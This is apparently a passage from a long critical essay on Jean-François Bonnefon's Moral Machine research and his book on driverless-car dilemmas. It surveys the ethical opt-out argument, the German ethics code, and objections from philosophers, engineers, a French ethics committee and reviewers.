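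In 2019 and 2020, Bonnefon was president of the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility, according to his CV at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. In its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the group recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than they would with human drivers. It also thought that cars could take extra care around pedestrians and cyclists to make up for their greater vulnerability. The group did not prescribe whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, but it would accept the outcome if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving.

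The Moral Machine's results help only a little with these recommendations. The website's scenarios include no cyclists, and its clearest findings concern age and the number of victims, not the choice between pedestrians and passengers.

### The ethical opt-out

Bonnefon's main reason for consulting the public is that people can refuse to use a machine. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine that ethicists agree on the best rules for driverless cars. If people find those rules unacceptable, they will not buy the cars, and the rules will save nobody. The team calls this the ethical opt-out, and the social dilemma in their first surveys is an example. People can opt out of other technologies too. Those who dislike how an algorithm allocates kidneys can decline to become donors, and American voters can elect judges who promise not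 to use sentencing software.

This argument does not depend on the public being right. The team accepts that ethicists have thought more deeply about these questions than most people, and calls itself "agnostic" about whether to educate the public or accommodate it. Both require finding out what people currently accept.

But the opt-out gives some people much more influence than others. A buyer can reject a car that might sacrifice its passengers, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of a street where other people's cars protect their passengers first. Pedestrians can only complain, protest or vote. A company that worried only about losing customers would listen mostly to passengers.

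Mercedes-Benz faced both kinds of pressure in October 2016. Christoph von Hugo, one of its safety managers, told the magazine Car and Driver that the company's driverless cars would save the people inside. He reasoned that a car could fairly reliably save its occupants, but that if it sacrificed them, the outcome for the people outside would still be uncertain. After hostile headlines, the parent company, Daimler, said the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh human lives.

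Von Hugo's reason has some force, but it does not justify always putting passengers first. Suppose staying on course is certain to save a car's only passenger but kill the pedestrians ahead, while swerving would kill the passenger and give each pedestrian a 60% chance of survival. With one pedestrian in the road, staying on course saves more people on average. With three, swerving saves an average of 1.8 people, while staying on course saves one.

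The same month, Barack Obama discussed a similar case in an interview with Wired. He called it a moral decision and asked who would set the rules. The title of Bonnefon's chapter "Mercedes-Benz vs. Barack Obama" almost certainly refers to these two interviews.

Asking the public about driverless-car dilemmas might frighten people away from the cars. The team tested this on 264 Americans who had never heard of such dilemmas. Half read three dilemmas before giving their views on driverless cars, and the other half read them afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly in fear, excitement, expected safety or willingness to buy. The evidence favoured no effect by about 7 to 1 for expected safety but only about 2 to 1 for excitement, so the dilemmas may have made people slightly less excited.

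Nobody has yet tested the opt-out on the road. Millions of people have ridden in Waymo's cars, probably without asking whom the car would save in a dilemma. That suggests many passengers don't need to know the rule before they get in, but it doesn't show how they would react if a company announced that its cars would sometimes sacrifice them.

### The German code and the public's preference

Expert advice and the Moral Machine's results conflict most clearly over age. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published a code for automated driving. The code prohibited cars from choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex, though it did not rule out programming them to reduce the number of people hurt. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young.

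In *Voiture autonome*, an article for the French newspaper Libération, Bonnefon (2017) took neither side, writing that it was not his team's role to debate the ethical merits of the German rule. But he predicted a scandal the first time a car killed a child to avoid endangering an adult, and warned that such accidents could put people off driverless cars. He treated the commission's judgment as a respectable moral position and used the public's preference to predict how people would react. He said the aim was to anticipate public opinion and measure the risk, not to press lawmakers to follow the public.

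He may be too confident in his forecast. In the French article, he takes the rule to forbid saving a child at the cost of an adult's life, but a car that ignored age would still save the child in some accidents. Many people told Bigman and Gray that a car should ignore age, and they might be outraged by a particular child's death without blaming the rule.

In the book, Bonnefon goes beyond predicting a scandal and gives the public a larger role. The excerpt ends with a call to "decide together which lives we want to save". He does not say there how a society should make that decision, or what should happen if the majority wants something that an ethics commission has ruled out.

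Bonnefon has kept the core of this position. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* (2025), he argued that lists of ethical principles are often not enough, because machines need quantitative guidance when the principles conflict. He wrote that researchers have to find out what humans want if machines are to act accordingly, and he cited the Moral Machine paper in support. But his reason has changed somewhat. In 2017 he warned that people might reject the cars, whereas the editorial does not mention people opting out and treats matching machines to human values as a goal in itself.

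## What critics and reviewers object to

Far more people have criticised the Moral Machine than have reviewed Bonnefon's book. Engineers complained early on that the accidents shown on the website hardly ever happen. Philosophers, writing mostly after the *Nature* paper came out in October 2018, disputed that popular answers can show how a car should behave.

### Accidents that hardly ever happen

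In their memoir of October 2018, Awad and Dsouza recall that a prominent roboticist dismissed the project as "pure mental masturbation dressed up as moral philosophy". A machine-learning researcher said that the trolley problem had not been critical even for trolleys. On Reddit, confused players asked why the car couldn't just stop.

Karl Iagnemma, an engineer who was building driverless cars, argued in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that talk of deadly trolley dilemmas could delay cars that are reliably safer than human drivers. He reasoned that people overestimate vivid dangers and neglect the much larger number of ordinary crashes. An experiment by Bonnefon's team gives this little support, since reading three dilemmas did not make participants significantly more afraid of the cars. But the experiment tested only one short reading, not the years of headlines that worried Iagnemma.

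Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues in detail for simply braking. Jan Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student in Hamburg. He points to a United Nations regulation for cars that keep their lane automatically, which lets a car swerve to avoid a crash only under three conditions. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for everyone involved, must not cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path, and must not force another vehicle to slow down unmanageably.

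A car can rarely determine all that with certainty. Suppose that braking hard leaves a pedestrian with a 20% risk of death. Swerving would spare the pedestrian, but the car might hit someone it has not detected, with a 90% risk of killing them. If the chance of hitting such a person is 10%, swerving carries a 9% risk of a death and is the better choice. If the chance is 25%, the risk is 22.5% and braking is better. A car that cannot distinguish a 10% chance from a 25% chance has no good reason to swerve, so Hölzer wants braking to be the default until cars can estimate such risks reliably.

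This does not quite address the Moral Machine's scenarios, in which the brakes have failed. Braking in lane is also a rule about whom to hit, as Bonnefon and his colleagues pointed out in 2015, so the remaining dispute is whether anyone needs to consult the public about that rule. If asked, the public might well agree with Hölzer, since staying on course was the most popular impartial rule in the 2025 surveys by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman.

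Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that other design choices matter far more morally than trolley cases do. She starts with the mathematical model behind the software, called a partially observable Markov decision process. A car that uses this model never has certain information about its surroundings. Its software assigns a probability to each possibility, calculates how bad each action would be in each case, and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

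Suppose a self-driving car detects a shape that may be a pedestrian or a shadow. If its engineers set the penalty for braking at 1 and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 1,000, the car brakes whenever it estimates the chance of a pedestrian at more than 1 in 1,000. If they raise the second penalty to 10,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The engineers have then made the car more cautious and the ride jerkier without considering a choice between two victims.

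In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan replies that people who dismiss the accidents as rare are "missing the point", because a car's position in its lane already shifts risk between cyclists and passengers. He says the trolley problem was always a simplified picture of such trade-offs. Bonnefon likewise grants that the website's scenarios are "extremely improbable" and turns to the statistical trolley problem.

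That shift keeps the team's question relevant, but answering it mostly requires data other than the website's. Visitors chose between certain deaths, while a regulator needs to know how much extra risk to one group people would accept to reduce the risk to another. The headline results don't show this. Visitors spared the younger group in 75% of choices. They might think it worth injuring two adults to protect one child, or they might use age only to break a tie, and the figure would be 75% either way. These two views would lead a regulator to very different decisions about how much room cars should give children.

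### Whether popular answers can be wrong

The best-known philosophical attack, Jaques's *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), came a few months after the *Nature* paper. Jaques considers many of the public's preferences seriously wrong and some of them repugnant, such as sparing the rich over the poor. She points out that societies don't usually treat a majority's preferences as a reliable guide to what they should do, which is why the US Constitution protects minorities. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the bioethicist John Harris similarly argues that public agreement with a preference doesn't morally entitle anyone to program it into a car.

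But Jaques regards the gap between popular and right as a secondary problem. Her main objection is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone who asks what they would do in one accident overlooks what happens when every car follows the same rule. She tries out three rules:

- If cars swerve away from babies and into elderly people, she argues, a supermarket car park becomes safe for children and deadly for the old, who lose their access to public places.
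- If cars avoid pedestrians in the road even by driving onto the pavement, the pavement becomes the dangerous place and everyone has a reason to walk in the road.
- If cars spare only pedestrians who are crossing legally, the rule amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

Jaques concludes that a society should often refuse to choose whom a car should spare and change the street instead. It can add guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines so that cars can nearly always stop in time. For the remaining cases, she suggests that the fairest rule may be to leave the outcome to chance.

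Her car park example exaggerates the effect of a rule about unavoidable crashes, because such crashes are rare. In roughly 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had six injury crashes with pedestrians. Even if a child had been the alternative victim in all six, a rule favouring children would have shifted six injuries onto older people across several cities. That would be unfair, but it would not stop anyone from going to the shops. The example works better for ordinary driving, where cars might pass older pedestrians a little more closely thousands of times a day to leave more room for children.

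Like Bonnefon, Jaques asks what happens when a whole fleet drives the same way. But Bonnefon wants people to decide together how to distribute the risk, while Jaques would first look for ways to remove it. She also doubts that anyone can learn what people would think of a policy from a quiz about single accidents.

Awad and Dsouza, two members of the team, wrote in 2018 that they were not recommending that the data be used to train real cars or trying to replace moral philosophy. They wanted to start a conversation among the public, industry, legislators and philosophers. This partly answers Jaques, who describes the website as an attempt to crowdsource guidelines for programming. Bonnefon's concept of the ethical opt-out offers another answer, because even a morally wrong preference can predict whether people will use the cars.

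Neither reply answers Jaques's complaint about the framing. She argues that by labelling victims as homeless people or executives and saying little else about them, the designers suggested that these labels mattered and invited visitors to express their biases. Results skewed by this framing could mislead a public debate as easily as a programmer. Hölzer cites evidence on social status that supports her. In Bigman and Gray's research, the share of people who preferred to save those of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once they could choose equal treatment.

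The philosopher Hubert Etienne went further in his talk *When AI ethics goes astray*, given at an Oxford seminar in November 2019. According to the abstract, he considered the team's whole approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". He also saw a danger to democracy in theories of computational social choice, the study of how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision. Bonnefon's call for people to decide together does not address that worry.

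Paulo and Kirchmair propose a procedure for such decisions in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the book that Hölzer's article reviews. They adapt a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which treats a policy as better supported the more closely it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Researchers first discard preferences that reflect bias or poor survey design. Where the result is unclear, they use human rights to decide.

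On age, for example, the public is divided, as the dispute with Bigman and Gray showed, and so are moral theories. Kantian ethics forbids choosing by personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more years left. Paulo and Kirchmair then turn to the right to equality and conclude that cars should ignore age. Hölzer likes the approach but complains that they do not explain how to weigh opinion against theory. He also suspects that human rights add little, because they may only restate the Kantian position.

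Hölzer also questions one of Paulo and Kirchmair's key figures. They report that when people could choose equal treatment in the second survey, 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer believes they swapped the two numbers, citing Bigman and Gray's supplementary data. If Hölzer is right, one of the few findings on which the two sides agree would be wrong.

He is probably mistaken. About 40% chose equality in the first survey, and the second survey described that option less attractively. A fall to 17.9% fits that change, whereas a rise to 81.6% would mean that support for equality had doubled despite the less attractive wording.

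### Traits a car cannot see

Jaques objected in 2019 that the website told visitors who was an executive and who was homeless, information a car would not have. She pointed out that some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear Savile Row suits. She added that even a correct label would reveal little about a person's value to society, since a kind young doctor might save the life of a future Hitler and nobody could trace all the consequences of anyone's life.

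Hölzer extends the objection in his 2025 article, writing that current systems also cannot reliably detect age or gender, and cannot always count the people in front of them because one pedestrian may hide another. The counting problem affects the website's second-strongest result, the preference for saving more lives. A car that detects two people on the left and one on the right may steer right and kill the larger group, because more people may be hidden behind the one it detected.

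Age may be less of an obstacle than Hölzer suggests, since Google's first driverless-car software already distinguished children from adults. The software could make mistakes and still help predict how people would move, because mistaking a short adult for a child would only make the car more cautious than necessary. If a car used the same guess to choose a victim, that mistake could kill someone.

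Bonnefon defends including social status in the experiment. According to Hölzer, who cites the book, he explains that the team did so to highlight the limits of using such experiments to inform public policy. On this account, it does not matter that a car cannot recognise an executive, since nobody was supposed to program cars to favour one. The result served that purpose well because it showed that a very large survey can produce an answer that few people would want to adopt as a rule.

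But if the status result is a warning, the warning applies to the other traits too. The team collected the answers about age and fitness in the same way, from the same visitors, and the method can't distinguish preferences that policymakers should consider from those that should alarm them. Someone has to make that distinction on other grounds, as the German commission did when it rejected all choices based on personal features.

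Hölzer also describes how a car can treat people unequally without anyone having chosen it. Sensors detect small objects less well, which puts children at a disadvantage. The training data may include too few people from some groups, and an overall test score can hide the resulting errors. A system that detected 99% of adults and 97% of children at a certain distance would look excellent on average but miss children three times as often as adults. Engineers can reduce such gaps but may not be able to close them, so Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much inequality is acceptable. The public's wish to protect children is more useful here than in the website's dilemmas, because it gives engineers a reason to work on that gap first.

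### Taking the decision out of the car

France's national pilot committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN, considered the dilemma in *Le « véhicule autonome »*, an opinion it adopted on 7 April 2021, between the publication of the French and English editions of Bonnefon's book. The committee described the dilemma as a thought experiment about human moral choices that leaves out the technical conditions of a real accident, such as uncertain data and the time left before impact. It objected to stories in which the car "decides to kill", because the car carries out what its designers programmed and is not a moral agent. It also recommended replacing the term "autonomous vehicle" with "vehicle with automated driving" in regulations.

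The committee listed five possible responses, which a government could combine:

- Local authorities could restrict the cars, for example by banning them from certain urban areas.
- The cars could run in separate lanes, with manual driving everywhere else.
- The software could choose at random in a dilemma.
- Legislators could write explicit rules for dilemmas, provided that software can actually follow them.
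- The software could treat a dilemma like any other driving situation.

It made 19 recommendations on other matters but none on this one. The omission is understandable because the options conflict and each has a drawback, but it leaves manufacturers to choose among the last three.

The committee did recommend that citizens have a say in whether driverless cars should operate in their area at all, and that consultations on public transport cover the quality of service, the environment and jobs. Bonnefon's respondents could choose what a car should do but could not object to having driverless cars in their area.

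In *Auto-Correct* (ArtEZ Press, 2025), a cultural study of the driverless car, Maya Indira Ganesh shares the committee's dislike of treating the car as a moral agent. In the first chapter, *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, she argues that the Moral Machine turned ethics from something people do into a statistical method for regulating a vehicle and, through it, the streets around it. The focus on trolley problems also narrowed the debate, because values enter the technology at many other points, including its data, the companies that design it, and the laws and audits that govern it.

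Ganesh uses *Ethical Things*, a 2016 artwork by Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, to illustrate the problem. An electric fan placed between two people has to choose which one to cool. Its owner can enter their weight, religion, gender and education, and if the fan still cannot decide, it sends the question to a paid worker on Mechanical Turk, who has no stake in the answer. One worker chose the heavier person, reasoning that fat people sweat more.

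The team usually answers this criticism by saying that the Moral Machine was meant to provoke thought, not to direct how anyone builds a car. Engineers and philosophers told Ganesh the same in interviews. She accepts this, but it does not answer her criticism, which is about the habits of thought that such projects encourage. In *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, an interview with Dmitry Muravyov, she accepts that building values into machines can work on a small scale, as when software removes violent extremist material, but not for cars in a whole city.

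Her forecast that statistical analysis will replace human ways of resolving moral conflicts looks too strong for driverless cars. A 2021 German law forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, regardless of what the website's visitors preferred. Legislators adopted that rule through the ordinary process, after an ethics commission had debated the question.

The forecast fits research on language models better. In studies such as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, researchers have given these models the Moral Machine's scenarios and scored their answers against the human ones. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, had already argued that using dilemmas to validate decision-making software misapplies philosophical thought experiments. Trolley cases have no agreed answers to mark a machine against. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical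 perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, want researchers to state which values they are testing for and whose values those are. The Moral Machine's values come from a largely young and male group of volunteers, so a high score shows that a model resembles those people but doesn't show that its judgments are good.

### Reviews of the book

Reviews of *The Car That Knew Too Much* are scarce. Penguin Random House, which distributes the English edition, quotes praise only from Publishers Weekly. Few if any scholarly reviews seem to exist in French or English.

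Publishers Weekly reviewed the book favourably on 27 September 2021, calling it thoughtful and provocative and praising Bonnefon's "tact and curiosity". The short review raises no objections and focuses on the social dilemma, including Bonnefon's paradox that saving more lives may require programming cars to save fewer. It describes the public as universally agreeing that cars should save the greatest number, although about a quarter of respondents in the team's first published survey did not agree.

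The science writer Brian Clegg, who had taken part in the experiment, gave the book four stars in November 2021. He most enjoyed its account of how researchers work, including their efforts to get into famous journals and what it is like to receive a bad peer review. But he thought Bonnefon spent too long on his colleagues' personalities and on where and how they had met.

More seriously, Clegg found it bizarre that the team had asked about traits no car could detect, and felt that Bonnefon did not adequately defend the decision. Bonnefon does give a reason for including social status, if Hölzer reports him correctly, so Clegg either missed it or was not persuaded. But a reason for including one trait out of several would not answer most of his complaint.

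Clegg also thought Bonnefon had neglected the difference between real and statistical victims. In Bonnefon's example, the five people driverless cars kill can be identified, and their families may sue the manufacturer. Nobody can identify the two people the cars save, so no family will campaign for the cars. Clegg concluded that, as with vaccines, the cars would have to save many more lives than they take before the public accepted them. Bonnefon and his colleagues made a similar point in their 2021 paper on safety, which discussed the attention Elaine Herzberg's death received, so the gap is in the book more than in their thinking.

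Finally, Clegg considered it very reasonable for a carmaker to protect a passenger it can definitely save over a pedestrian it can only possibly save, and thought Bonnefon had not properly answered this argument. He suspected that certainty also affects how people respond to the original trolley cases. Turning a tram onto another track is sure to work, but anyone asked to push a man off a bridge may doubt that his body would stop the tram. Philosophers stipulate that it would, but respondents don't necessarily believe them. If Clegg is right, some of what researchers interpret as a moral distinction is a sensible judgment about the odds. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not make such a judgment, because it displayed a skull over each person who would die.
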